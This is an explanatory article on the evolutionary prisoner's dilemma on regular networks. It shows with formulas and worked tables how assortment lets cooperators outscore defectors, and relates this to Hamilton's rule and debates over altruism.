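# How self-assortment lets cooperators outscore defectors on homogeneous networks in the prisoner's dilemma

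## The prisoner's dilemma on a network where everyone has the same number of neighbours

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviours become common or rare in a population when the success of each depends on what others do. As in classical game theory, each player receives a payoff, a number that measures how well they did in an encounter, but the theory does not assume that players choose by reasoning. Each player simply has a strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common, either because the players who use them leave more offspring or because other players copy them.

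The prisoner's dilemma is the field's standard model of cooperation. Two players do well by helping each other, but each does better still by withholding help. Helpers die out if players meet at random. On a network where players meet only their neighbours, helpers can earn more on average than players who withhold help. This can happen even when everyone has the same number of neighbours, provided that helpers are mostly next to other helpers.

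### The game and two simpler versions of it

Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators each receive R, the reward, and two defectors each receive P, the punishment. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Hauert (2002) points out in *Effects of Space in 2 × 2 Games* that this ranking alone means a player is always better off defecting. Defection earns T instead of R against a cooperator, and P instead of S against a defector. So both players defect and receive P, although both would have preferred R. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by switching alone.

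Many real situations look like a prisoner's dilemma, though it is hard to be sure that any one of them is. In *Mathematical Models of Cooperation*, Hauert lists meerkats that stand guard while others feed and yeast cells that release enzymes their neighbours can use, but warns that nobody has settled whether these organisms play a prisoner's dilemma or some milder game. The prisoner's dilemma is best treated as the harder case for cooperation.

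Four free numbers are more than most calculations need, and two reduced versions do most of the work in the literature. Martin Nowak and Robert May used the weak prisoner's dilemma in 1992, when they first put the game on a lattice. It sets R = 1 and P = S = 0, which leaves only T to vary, somewhere above 1. With T = 2, a player's payoffs are:

| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
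| **Player cooperates** | R = 1 | S = 0 |
| **Player defects** | T = 2 | P = 0 |

The dilemma is weak because a player gets nothing against a defector whatever it does (the right-hand column), so P and S tie and the ranking is no longer strict. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, report that the tie matters little on a lattice, since Nowak and May found the same qualitative behaviour when they set S slightly below zero. The notation causes more trouble, because Miller and Knowles (2016), in *A Minimal Model for the Emergence of Cooperation in Randomly Growing Networks*, follow the common habit of writing b for the temptation payoff, and b means something else in the other reduced game.

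That other game is the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, with b larger than c, and a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, spell out the translation: T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. With b = 3 and c = 1 the payoffs are:

| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 2 | S = −1 |
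| **Player defects** | T = 3 | P = 0 |

Here the ranking is strict, and unlike in the general prisoner's dilemma, switching from cooperation to defection always gains a player exactly c, whether the partner cooperates (3 instead of 2) or defects (0 instead of −1). What a player receives depends only on its partner's choice, and what it gives up depends only on its own, which is why so much of the algebra in this field uses b and c. In the weak game, defecting gains a player T − 1 against a cooperator and nothing against a defector.

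### Players on a regular network

In these models, each node of the network is a player, and its neighbours are the players it is linked to. In each round, a player either cooperates with all its neighbours or defects against all of them. Players have no memory, so they cannot retaliate or respond to reputation.

The player meets all its neighbours in turn and adds up the payoffs. If it has k neighbours, of whom n cooperate, its score is

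- nR + (k − n)S if it cooperates,
- nT + (k − n)P if it defects.

A cooperator with n cooperators among its k neighbours scores nb − kc in the donation game and n in the weak game, while a defector with the same neighbours scores nb and nT. This total is the player's fitness. In biological models it determines how many offspring the player leaves, and in cultural models how likely others are to copy its strategy. The copying rule differs between models and matters a good deal, but it does not affect how the scores are calculated.

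Mathematicians call a network regular when every player has the same number of neighbours, k, and much of the literature on cooperation calls it homogeneous. On an irregular network, a well-connected player can score highly just by playing more games. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, studied irregular networks under weak selection, where the game has only a small effect on fitness. They found that the chance of a single cooperator's strategy taking over the whole population depends crucially on how many neighbours that cooperator has. On a regular network everyone plays k games, so total and average payoff rank the players identically, and adding a constant to all four payoffs shifts every score by the same amount. Any difference in score between two players comes from their own strategies and those of their neighbours.

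The simplest regular network to picture is a square grid with a player in each square. If players meet those to the north, east, south and west, k is 4 (the von Neumann neighbourhood). If they also meet those diagonally next to them, k is 8 (the Moore neighbourhood). Players at the margin would have fewer neighbours, so modellers usually join the left edge to the right and the top to the bottom. None of a player's neighbours are neighbours of each other when k is 4, but many are when k is 8, and the four players in a two-by-two block then all play one another.

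In much of their work, Nowak and May also had each player play against its own strategy, which makes nine games per player on the eight-neighbour lattice. The extra game favours cooperators, as Szabó and Fáth note, because a cooperator earns R from it and a defector only P. This matters when comparing published figures.

Links in a regular network need not depend on where players are located. Hauert and Szabó start from a square lattice and replace local links with links to players anywhere in the population, while keeping every player's number of links the same. Replacing every link produces a random regular network. On the four-neighbour lattice, a player's northern and eastern neighbours are both also linked to the player diagonally between them. On a large random regular network such short loops are rare, and the links around any one player branch outward like a tree. Players can therefore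 have quite different opportunities for forming groups on a lattice and a random network with the same k.

### What happens when everyone meets everyone

The benchmark is a well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Let x be the fraction of players who cooperate. In the donation game, any player's partner cooperates with probability x and, if it does, gives the player b. A cooperator also loses c in every game. Cooperators therefore average xb − c per game, and defectors average xb.

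The gap is c and does not depend on x. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators average 1.7 per game and defectors 2.7 when nine-tenths of the population cooperates. When one-tenth cooperates, both payoffs fall, to −0.7 and 0.3, but defectors still lead by 1.

To get from scores to numbers, theorists use the replicator equation. It makes a strategy's share of the population grow in proportion to that share and to how far the strategy's average payoff exceeds the average for the whole population, which here is x(b − c). Hauert applies it to the cooperators, and the algebra takes one line:

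dx/dt = x[(xb − c) − x(b − c)] = −c·x(1 − x).

The right-hand side is negative for every x between 0 and 1, so cooperators decline from any starting fraction and eventually vanish. The ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks exponentially at rate c, so with c = 1 cooperators fall from 99 per cent of the population to 1 per cent in about 9.2 units of time. By reducing x, selection also lowers the population's average payoff, from nearly b − c to nearly zero.

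The equation also applies to imitation, so it doesn't need a biological interpretation. In Hauert's 2002 paper, each player compares payoffs with one randomly chosen player and, if the other's is higher, adopts that player's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. In a large population, this leads to the same equation.

Defectors also outscore cooperators in the general prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators average xR + (1 − x)S and defectors average xT + (1 − x)P, so defectors lead at every x because T > R and P > S. In the weak game the averages are x and xT. The gap there narrows as cooperators become scarce, so their decline slows but never reverses. A finite population puts cooperators slightly further behind, because a cooperator cannot be its own partner and so meets fewer cooperators than a defector does. With N players, the gap in the donation game is c + b/(N − 1),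 or 1.03 in a population of 101 with the payoffs above.

Neither a small number of partners nor an equal number of neighbours is enough to sustain cooperation. Szabó and Fáth describe two set-ups that both produce the well-mixed result in a large population. In one, every player is linked to every other, which makes the network regular. In the other, each player has only a handful of partners but draws new ones at random every round. Neither set-up creates a lasting connection between a player's strategy and the strategies around it.

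### Two things called homogeneous

The word "homogeneous" can be confusing because it has two meanings in this field. It can describe a network in which every player has the same number of neighbours, or an arrangement of strategies in which cooperators and defectors are evenly mixed. Miller and Knowles use it both ways within a few paragraphs. They define a homogeneously structured network as one in which every node has the same number of neighbours, k. They then call an arrangement on such a network homogeneous if each player has two cooperators and two defectors as neighbours, and non-homogeneous if players with the same strategy sit next to each other.

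So cooperators can do well on a homogeneous network, but they don't do well in a homogeneous population if that means an even mixture. Some papers, such as Hauert and Szabó's, also call a state homogeneous when every player has the same strategy, which is nearly the opposite of an even mixture. It is safest to check each time whether the word refers to the links or to the players.

On a regular network, every player has the same number of neighbours, but the number of those neighbours who cooperate can vary. On a lattice with a thousand cooperators and a thousand defectors, the cooperators can fill one half, alternate with the defectors like the colours on a chessboard, or be scattered at random. The network and the fraction of cooperators, x, are the same in all three cases.

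### The puzzle

Scores for a player with four neighbours show what is at stake. The payoffs are those of the two small tables above.

| Cooperating neighbours | Donation game: cooperator | Donation game: defector | Weak game: cooperator | Weak game: defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 8 |

In any row, the cooperator and the defector have the same neighbours, and the defector never scores less. In the donation game it leads by kc, here 4 points. In the weak game it leads by n(T − 1), which is zero only when the player has no cooperating neighbours. This holds on any network, because it follows from adding up the ranking T > R > P > S over k games.

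Comparing across rows gives a different result. In the donation game, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators scores 8, while a defector with two cooperating neighbours scores 6. The cooperator would have scored 12 by defecting in the same spot, but it still outscores the defector because it has more cooperating neighbours. For cooperators to have the higher average score, they must have more cooperating neighbours on average than defectors do, by enough to offset the payoff they lose by cooperating. This is impossible in a well-mixed population, where both strategies meet cooperators at the same rate. It is possible on a regular network, but not guaranteed.

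Whether this explains cooperation depends on how rearranging the players changes the two average scores when the numbers of cooperators and defectors stay fixed, and on whether defectors can also gain by grouping together. It also depends on what produces the grouping. Nobody places the players, and in most of these models they cannot recognise their own kind, so an ordinary process such as copying, moving or dying has to bring like next to like. Miller and Knowles describe this as strategies self-assorting. A higher average score also does not guarantee that cooperators will become more numerous, because players copy their neighbours, not the population average, and a cooperator deep inside a group may have no defectors nearby to convert.

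## How the scores change when cooperators are grouped, mixed or alternated with defectors

Miller and Knowles illustrate the effect of arrangement with three drawings of the same network, which differ only in where the cooperators and defectors are placed. Half the players cooperate, and the game is the weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 2. Each player has four neighbours, except those at the edge of the drawing, who have fewer. Miller and Knowles therefore extrapolate the average scores to a large network, where edges hardly matter.

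In the evenly mixed arrangement, every player has two cooperating and two defecting neighbours, so each cooperator scores 2 and each defector 4. In the alternated arrangement, all of a player's neighbours hold the opposite strategy, so cooperators score 0 and defectors 8. In the grouped arrangement, players whose neighbours all share their strategy score 4 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. Along a straight border between the groups on a square grid, cooperators score 3 and defectors 2. As the network grows, the border takes up a smaller share of it, so the average scores approach 4 for cooperators and 0 for defectors.

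The square grid also allows intermediate arrangements, such as alternating horizontal bands of cooperators and defectors, all equally deep. If each band is one row deep, players match their neighbours to the left and right but not those above and below, so half of each player's neighbours are cooperators, as in the even mixture. If the bands are two rows deep, every cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and every defector has one, so cooperators outscore defectors by 3 to 2. On a 100 by 100 grid with opposite edges joined, split into a cooperating half and a defecting half, cooperators average 3.96 and defectors 0.08.

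### Counting the links between cooperators and defectors

Most arrangements are less tidy than bands, so it helps to have a number for how grouped they are.

Let u be the chance that a randomly chosen neighbour of a cooperator is a cooperator, and v the chance that a randomly chosen neighbour of a defector is. The assortment, r, is the difference between them:

r = u − v.

On a regular network, r and the fraction of cooperators, x, determine both u and v. The reason is that every link between a cooperator and a defector has one end at each, so counting these links from the cooperators' side must give the same total as counting them from the defectors' side. In a population of N players there are xN cooperators with k links each, and a share 1 − u of those links lead to defectors. There are (1 − x)N defectors with k links each, and a share v of those lead to cooperators. Therefore

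kxN(1 − u) = k(1 − x)Nv.

Cancelling kN and substituting u = v + r gives

v = (1 − r)x and u = r + (1 − r)x.

In the weak game a cooperator earns 1 from each cooperating neighbour and a defector earns T, so the average scores are

- k[r + (1 − r)x] for cooperators,
- kT(1 − r)x for defectors.

Iyer and Killingback (2020), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Assortative Interactions*, reach the same form from a different starting point. In their model there is no network. A player meets someone with its own strategy with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. This gives average payoffs per game for any two-strategy game:

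- rR + (1 − r)[xR + (1 − x)S] for cooperators,
- rP + (1 − r)[xT + (1 − x)P] for defectors.

Multiplying by k turns these into scores on a regular network.

Iyer and Killingback keep r between 0 and 1 because it is a probability in their model, whereas r on a network can be negative. They also expect that a model allowing negative values would need a separate degree of assortment for each strategy. Van Cleve and Akçay (2014), in *Pathways to social evolution*, use separate values for cooperators and defectors. On a regular network the two values must be equal, because every link from a cooperator to a defector is also a link from a defector to a cooperator.

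For k = 4, T = 2 and equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, the formulas give these scores:

| Assortment r | Example on a square grid | Cooperators' average | Defectors' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Chessboard | 0 | 8 |
| 0 | Bands one row deep | 2 | 4 |
| 1/3 | Bands in the repeating order one, one, two, two rows | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 1/2 | Bands two rows deep | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | Two halves of an ever larger grid | 4 | 0 |

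In the top row, r can approach 1 but never reach it, because a connected network that contains both strategies must have at least one link between a cooperator and a defector. In the bottom row, r can reach −1 only when there are equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. If a quarter of the players cooperate, there are too few of them to surround every defector, so r cannot fall below −1/3.

Cooperators' scores rise down the table, while defectors' scores fall even though defectors are also sitting with their own kind.

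### How much assortment cooperators need

Setting the two average scores in the weak game equal gives the break-even assortment:

r = (T − 1)x / [1 + (T − 1)x].

With T = 2 and x = 1/2, cooperators need r above 0.5/1.5, or 1/3, to outscore defectors. A larger temptation raises this threshold. At T = 3 it is 1/2, and cooperators and defectors arranged in bands two rows deep score 3 points each.

The break-even r also rises with x. In the donation game it does not depend on x. Cooperators average k(ub − c) and defectors kvb, a difference of k(rb − c), so cooperators are ahead whenever r exceeds c/b. The next table compares the two games, with T = 2 in the first and b = 3 and c = 1 in the donation game.

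| Fraction of cooperators x | Break-even r, weak game | Break-even r, donation game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Cooperating always has a cost of c in the donation game, but in the weak game it has a cost only against cooperators, so the cost rises as cooperators become more common.

Whether cooperators lead depends on the ratio of u to v in the weak game and on the difference between them in the donation game. In the weak game, cooperators lead when they have more than T times as many cooperating neighbours as defectors do (u > Tv). When cooperators are scarce, v is small and a modest amount of grouping makes the ratio large. When nearly everyone cooperates, even defectors have plenty of cooperating neighbours, so it takes much more grouping for cooperators to have twice as many. In the donation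 game, cooperators always need a surplus of kc/b cooperating neighbours over defectors, which is 1.33 out of four with these payoffs.

It is therefore risky to apply a threshold from one game to the other. When r = 0.25, cooperators outscore defectors in the weak game if a tenth of the players cooperate, but score lower than defectors if three-quarters do. In the donation game, cooperators score lower in both cases.

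### Why random placement is not the same as even mixing

Three situations have r at or near zero: an even mixture, a random scattering of strategies over the network, and a well-mixed population. With the example's payoffs and four games per player, cooperators average 2 and defectors 4 in all three, but the spread of individual scores differs.

In the even mixture, every cooperator scores exactly 2 and every defector exactly 4. In a large well-mixed population where everyone plays everyone, all players with the same strategy also get the same score. If players instead draw a few new partners each round, their scores vary, but a player who draws good partners keeps them for only one round.

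Random placement gives some players more cooperating neighbours than others, an advantage they keep until somebody changes strategy. The number of cooperators among a player's four neighbours follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in four coin tosses when x = 1/2. In that case, one player in sixteen has no cooperating neighbours, a quarter have one, three-eighths have two, a quarter have three, and one in sixteen has four. Cooperators' scores therefore range from 0 to 4 and defectors' from 0 to 8. Although defectors average twice as much, a cooperator outscores a defector from a distant part of the network about 14 per cent of the time, which never happens in the even mixture.

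Because players are placed at random, r is not exactly zero in any particular population. With 2,000 players on a four-neighbour network, it usually lies within about 0.03 of zero, far below the break-even of 1/3. Small patches can differ much more from the average. *Reducing the Heterogeneity of Payoffs* (2009) observes that when a simulation assigns strategies at random on a lattice, some clusters of cooperators exist before any player has copied another. A cooperator on the edge of such a cluster has one to three cooperating neighbours, so it scores 1, 2 or 3 in the weak game. A defector next to it scores at least T. Which of the two scores higher depends on how many cooperating neighbours each has.

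*The topological issues of cooperation* (2011) gives a formula for the probability that a randomly placed cooperator starts with at least two cooperating neighbours and with more of them than any neighbouring defector has. On a four-neighbour network, such a cooperator outscores every defector next to it as long as T is below 1.5. When a tenth of the players cooperate, the probability is about 3 per cent for each cooperator, which means about six such cooperators in a population of 2,000. When half the players cooperate, it is about 19 per cent. The formula treats the surroundings of neighbouring players as independent, which suits a large random regular network better than a lattice, where two neighbours of the same player often share another neighbour.

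Many simulations begin with random placement, which papers sometimes describe as well mixed. That description is accurate for the average scores but misleading about what can happen next, because in a truly even mixture no cooperator outscores the defectors beside it.

### Payoff from oneself and payoff from others

The comparison of u and v also applies outside networks. Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, use it to build a general account of how altruism evolves, where altruism means behaviour that helps others but lowers one's own payoff. They divide each player's payoff into a part from its own behaviour and a part from the behaviour of those it interacts with, which they call its interaction environment.

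In the donation game on a network, a cooperator loses kc through its own behaviour and a defector loses nothing. Both gain b from each cooperating neighbour. With k = 4, b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators start 4 points behind and can catch up only by having more cooperating neighbours than defectors have. When the two strategies alternate in bands one row deep, both receive 6 points from their neighbours, so cooperators score 2 and defectors 6. In bands two rows deep, cooperators receive 9 points and defectors 3, so cooperators score 5 and defectors 3.

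Fletcher and Doebeli use the public goods game. Each cooperator gives up c to add b to a common pot, which all members of the group, including the cooperator, share equally. In a group of five with b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator gets back 0.6 from its own contribution, a net loss of 0.4. Defectors always do better than cooperators within the same group, but scores across the whole population also depend on how many cooperating partners each strategy has on average. With these numbers, cooperators need an average of at least two-thirds of a cooperating partner more than defectors have to match or outscore them. If groups form at random, both strategies have the same average number of cooperating partners, so cooperators score lower.

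The interaction environment can outweigh the payoffs, as two extreme cases show. If cooperators interact only with cooperators and defectors only with defectors, cooperators score higher whenever b exceeds c. If every group contains exactly one cooperator, cooperators score lower for any positive c, because defectors always have one cooperating partner and cooperators have none.

The second case also shows that a common shortcut for predicting whether cooperators outscore defectors can fail. Some biologists distinguish strong altruism, where a cooperator's share of its own contribution is less than the cost, from weak altruism, where it is more. In random groups, only weak altruists do better than defectors. In groups with a single cooperator, the cooperator scores less than the defectors whether its altruism is weak or strong. If b is 10 in a group of five, for example, the cooperator has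 a net gain of 1 from its own contribution, but each defector in the group receives 2.

### Hamilton's rule as a statement about assortment

The condition r > c/b resembles a well-known result in biology. In the 1960s W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives can become more common when rb > c, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness.

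Relatedness in this rule is a measure of assortment. Kay, Keller and Lehmann (2020), in *The evolution of altruism and the serial rediscovery*, describe it as how much more likely a recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's version of the gene. Similarly, for links, r equals (u − x)/(1 − x), the amount by which a cooperator's chance of having a cooperating neighbour (u) exceeds the population average (x), divided by the largest possible excess. Fletcher and Doebeli derive a version of the rule from their own condition. Their r counts a player among the recipients of its own contribution, so it is higher than a measure based only on partners. When each group has one cooperator, their r is zero, but the partner-only measure is negative because a cooperator has no cooperating partners and a defector has one.

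Fletcher and Zwick (2006), in *Unifying the Theories of Inclusive Fitness and Reciprocal Altruism*, trace how the meaning of relatedness, r, widened. At first it measured common descent. In the 1970s Hamilton broadened it to any statistical association between the genes of those who interact. In 1985 David Queller replaced the partner's genes with the partner's behaviour, because help benefits a player whatever its cause. A player who always cooperates with cooperators can satisfy this version without sharing any genes with them.

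The weak game does not fit the simple rule, because the cost of cooperating depends on what the partner does. Queller's version deals with such games by adding a term, d, for the amount by which the payoff for mutual cooperation differs from b − c. As Fletcher and Zwick point out, even the most familiar prisoner's dilemma payoffs, 5, 3, 1 and 0, need this term: they correspond to b = 4, c = 1 and d = −1, plus a base payoff of 1. In the weak game b is T, c is zero and d is −(T − 1). The condition for cooperators to lead, rb + ud > c, then becomes

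rT > (T − 1)u.

This gives the same break-even point as before. It also shows that the dependence on x arises because u rises with the number of cooperators, and the penalty on mutual cooperation rises with u.

We can keep the form rb > c for such games by redefining b and c as the coefficients of the straight-line formula that best fits the payoffs in the population. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, asked whether c then still measures the cost of a helpful act. They calculated the cost that a hypothetical experiment on the act would find, and it differed from the fitted coefficient. The weak game shows a similar mismatch. With T = 2, a quarter of players cooperating and r = 1/2, the fitted cost is 0.42 per game. But a randomly chosen player, keeping its present neighbours, would earn on average only 0.25 less by cooperating than by defecting. The rule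 still correctly predicts which strategy scores higher, but its c no longer equals the payoff a player loses by cooperating.

Biologists disagree about how much such a general rule explains. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, the most general version applies to every case of natural selection, including those where r is zero. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, argues for a nested set of rules, each suited to a different way that fitness can depend on one's own behaviour and that of others. That approach seems more useful for regular networks, because a single threshold of c/b would hide the effect of x in the weak game.

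Even in the donation game, the payoffs b and c may differ from the b and c in Hamilton's rule, which stand for effects on lifetime survival and reproduction. Kay and colleagues warn that a game's payoffs almost never equal these effects unless players meet at random and only once. On a lattice, a cooperator's help also strengthens neighbours who may later compete with its own offspring for space. So r > c/b is the exact condition for cooperators to have the higher average score, but not a general condition for cooperation to evolve.

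### What an assortment value leaves open

An explanation based on assortment doesn't identify what caused the assortment. In bands two rows deep, r = 1/2 whether the players sorted themselves or an experimenter placed them. Fletcher and Doebeli accept this limitation as a consequence of the explanation's generality and say that the real problem is to find the biological mechanisms that produce assortment. Two candidates are limited movement of offspring and behaviour that depends on what a partner did before.

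Iyer and Killingback argue that assortment is still worth studying because a result that follows from positive assortment alone should hold for many different mechanisms. This is fair for the scores, since the formulas above depend only on r, x and the payoffs, and would give the same averages for any process that led to the same r. But the formulas don't determine which values of r a process will produce, or whether r will stay the same as cooperators become more or less common.

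Van Cleve and Akçay object to using a single number at all. In their model, players can be assorted by strategy and can also respond to their partners, repeating the partner's last move with some probability. If the assortment r and the probability of responding are both 1/2, cooperation is favoured when b/c exceeds 1.25, whereas adding the two into one index would put the threshold at 1. The two effects overlap because a cooperator gains nothing from responding to a partner who would have cooperated anyway. The objection matters for animals and people who remember one another, but not for the network models considered here, where players have no memory and the condition reduces to b/c > 1/r.

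Researchers also dispute whether assortment can replace relatedness as the explanation for cooperation. Fletcher and Doebeli argue that it can, using a thought experiment about bacteria. Two genes, A and B, each make their carrier produce a useful enzyme. An experimenter always pairs carriers of A with carriers of B, and pairs defectors with each other. Both genes spread, although no carrier of A ever helps another carrier of A. Fletcher and Doebeli admit that the set-up is very artificial, but it shows that help from others is enough for a cooperative gene to spread, regardless of which gene the helpers carry.

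Kay and colleagues instead examined widely cited models. Among 89 papers in which altruism evolved, 43 attributed it to something other than relatedness or denied that relatedness played a part. In all 43, interacting individuals were related, because offspring stayed near their parents or because players copied their neighbours. The survey includes the spatial games based on Nowak and May's lattice. When a player copies a neighbour's strategy, the two copies share an origin, which Kay and colleagues treat as cultural relatedness. The two positions can be reconciled, because the thought experiment shows that assortment without relatedness is possible in principle, while the survey suggests that the usual models do not contain it.

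Part of the dispute is over the definition of altruism, which does not affect the scores. Kay and colleagues reserve the term for behaviour that reduces the actor's expected survival or reproduction. Rosas (2010), in *Beyond inclusive fitness*, argues that Fletcher and Doebeli's approach implies a different concept, under which a cooperative act is altruistic whenever it needs positive assortment between altruists to evolve. He defends this concept against its critics and accepts that weak altruism and reciprocal help then count as genuine altruism. By his definition, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is altruistic because cooperators cannot outscore defectors when r is zero. Under the stricter definition, whether it is altruistic depends on its effects over a lifetime, which the payoff table does not show.

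Rosas also holds that traits that evolve in the altruists themselves control assortment. This fits animals that choose their partners better than it fits players on a lattice, who may be unable to choose their positions. Bourrat (2015), in *Distinguishing Natural Selection from Other Evolutionary Processes in the Evolution of Altruism*, counts altruists' success as natural selection if their altruism brings them together, but attributes it to their surroundings if they are together for an unrelated reason. By that standard, cooperators that someone has placed in one half of a grid owe their high scores to that placement.

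## Why defectors gain nothing from being grouped together

When r rises, cooperators and defectors both have more neighbours of their own type, but only the cooperators score more. This is because everyone does better with a cooperator for a partner, as Bergstrom (2002) observes in *Evolution of Social Behavior*. A cooperator earns more from a cooperating neighbour (R) than from a defecting one (S), and a defector also earns more from a cooperating neighbour (T) than from a defecting one (P). Grouping gives cooperators more cooperating neighbours and leaves defectors with fewer. Miller and Knowles conclude that defectors can benefit only from the opposite of self-assorting, which is to end up next to cooperators.

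### How defectors' scores fall as their group grows

On the four-neighbour grid, in the weak game with T = 2, a lone defector among cooperators scores 8. Two adjacent defectors score 6 each, because each has only three cooperating neighbours. In a two-by-two block, each defector scores 4. In a three-by-three block, the corner players score 4, those in the middle of a side score 2, and the one in the centre scores 0.

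*The topological issues of cooperation* points out that only the defectors on the border of a cooperators' cluster collect anything. A block's border grows more slowly than its area, so a larger block lowers the average score of defectors and raises that of cooperators, who lose points at the border. The table gives average scores for a square block of one strategy surrounded by the other.

| Width of block | Defectors among cooperators | Cooperators among defectors |
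|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 3.6 |

In some models, each player also plays a game against its own strategy. This game gives a defector P = 0, so the lone defector still scores 8. *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* includes this game, so a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours scores 5 there instead of 4. A lone defector scores 4T, which is higher only if T exceeds 1.25.

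The zero in the middle of the block comes from setting P = 0, but the decline does not. On any regular network the defectors' average score is

k[P + (T − P)(1 − r)x].

With the number of cooperators fixed, raising r lowers defectors' average score whenever T exceeds P, which is always true in a prisoner's dilemma. A larger P only makes the fall less steep. With the standard payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a defector scores 4 with four defecting neighbours and 20 with four cooperating ones.

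Defectors also lose their lead. The cooperators' average is k[S + (R − S)(r + (1 − r)x)], which rises with r because R exceeds S. Each unit of r therefore reduces the defectors' lead by

k[(T − P)x + (R − S)(1 − x)].

In the weak game with T = 2 and equal numbers of each strategy, this comes to 6 points. That is enough to turn the defectors' lead of 8 on the chessboard into a deficit of almost 4 when cooperators and defectors occupy separate halves.

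### Nobody would choose a defector

The same asymmetry appears when players pick their partners. *Positive and negative selective assortment* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert, 2025) models players who look over a sample of potential partners and pick one with their own strategy if they find one. As the sample grows, cooperators' average payoff per game approaches R and defectors' approaches P, the worse of the two payoffs a defector can get. If players instead pick partners with the opposite strategy, cooperators' average approaches S and defectors' approaches T. So defectors do best by seeking out cooperators, and those that can move may pursue them.

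Defectors can still end up together without wanting to. Bergstrom notes that if everyone could see who defects, cooperators would refuse to admit defectors to their groups, so defectors could group only with each other.

Nax and Rigos (2015), in *Assortativity evolving from social dilemmas*, model this conflict of interest as a vote. Players meet in pairs, and after each meeting they vote for more or less assortment based on the payoff they just received. When a cooperator meets a defector in the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperator always votes for more assortment and the defector always votes for less. In the long run, the only stable outcomes are no assortment and complete assortment. Which one a population reaches depends on the payoffs and on where it starts.

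### Cooperators cannot group without grouping defectors

On a regular network with a fixed number of each strategy, defectors cannot stay scattered while cooperators gather, though they would be better off if they could.

Each player has k links, so the cooperators together have a fixed number of link ends, and so do the defectors. A link between two cooperators uses two of the cooperators' ends, while a mixed link uses one end from each side. If the players rearrange to form one more link between cooperators, two mixed links must disappear. This frees two defector ends, which can only join each other because the cooperators have no free ends. Each additional link between cooperators therefore comes with one additional link between defectors.

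This bookkeeping depends on every player having the same number of games that count towards its payoff. In the model of Izquierdo and colleagues, a player's payoff comes only from the meetings it initiates, so the two strategies can be grouped to different degrees. In their example, with equal numbers of two types, the first type meets its own kind 70 per cent of the time, which is more than chance would produce, and the second only 40 per cent, which is less. This could not happen on a regular network, because the same mixed links would have to make up 30 per cent of one type's links and 60 per cent of the other's.

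Clustering in space therefore assorts both strategies, although only cooperators benefit, as *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) notes.

### What grouping does to the total score

Cooperators' gains need not equal defectors' losses. Two linked cooperators earn 2R between them, two linked defectors earn 2P, and a mixed pair earns T + S. Replacing one pair of cooperators and one pair of defectors with two mixed pairs therefore changes the population's total score by

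2(T + S − R − P).

In the weak game with T = 2, this is a gain of 2 points, so grouping lowers the total. In the donation game, T + S and R + P both equal b − c, so grouping doesn't change the total. The next table shows both games for four neighbours and equal numbers of each strategy, with b = 3 and c = 1 in the donation game.

| Arrangement | Links between cooperators | Mixed links | Links between defectors | Average score, weak game | Average score, donation game |
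|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4 | 4 |
| Bands one row deep | 25% | 50% | 25% | 3 | 4 |
| Bands two rows deep | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 2.5 | 4 |
| Two halves of an ever larger grid | 50% | 0% | 50% | 2 | 4 |

The constant column arises because every cooperator in the donation game loses kc and gives out kb, whoever its neighbours are. The arrangement only determines who receives the benefits. Rearranging the one-row bands into two separate halves raises each cooperator's score by 6 points and lowers each defector's by 6. In the weak game, the same move raises each cooperator's score by 2 points and lowers each defector's by 4.

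The ranking T > R > P > S does not determine whether grouping raises or lowers the total payoff. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −1, players average 6 on the chessboard and 8 in separate halves, so grouping raises the total. But this increase depends on those particular payoffs, and cooperators can outscore defectors without it.

In the weak or donation game, grouping can raise the population's average only by allowing cooperators to multiply. Suppose that T = 2 in the weak game, half the players cooperate and r stays at 0.6. The average score is 2.4, compared with 3 in an even mixture. But cooperators outscore defectors at this level of assortment however common they become, so under the replicator equation they take over, and the average rises to 4. Nax and Rigos prove more generally that, in the games they study, more assortment never lowers the best average at which the population can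 settle, though it may lower the average payoff while the number of cooperators is fixed.

A mix of cooperators and defectors can have a higher total payoff than universal cooperation. In *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games*, Szabó and Szolnoki (2011) identify the arrangement with the highest total on a four-neighbour grid when the number of cooperators can vary. With R = 1 and P = 0, it is universal cooperation if T + S is below 2 and a chessboard if T + S is above 2. In the example with T = 2 and S = 0, T + S is exactly 2, so the chessboard averages 4, the same as universal cooperation. Some papers, including *The topological issues of cooperation*, require 2R > T + S in their definition of the prisoner's dilemma, which rules out the chessboard as the best arrangement.

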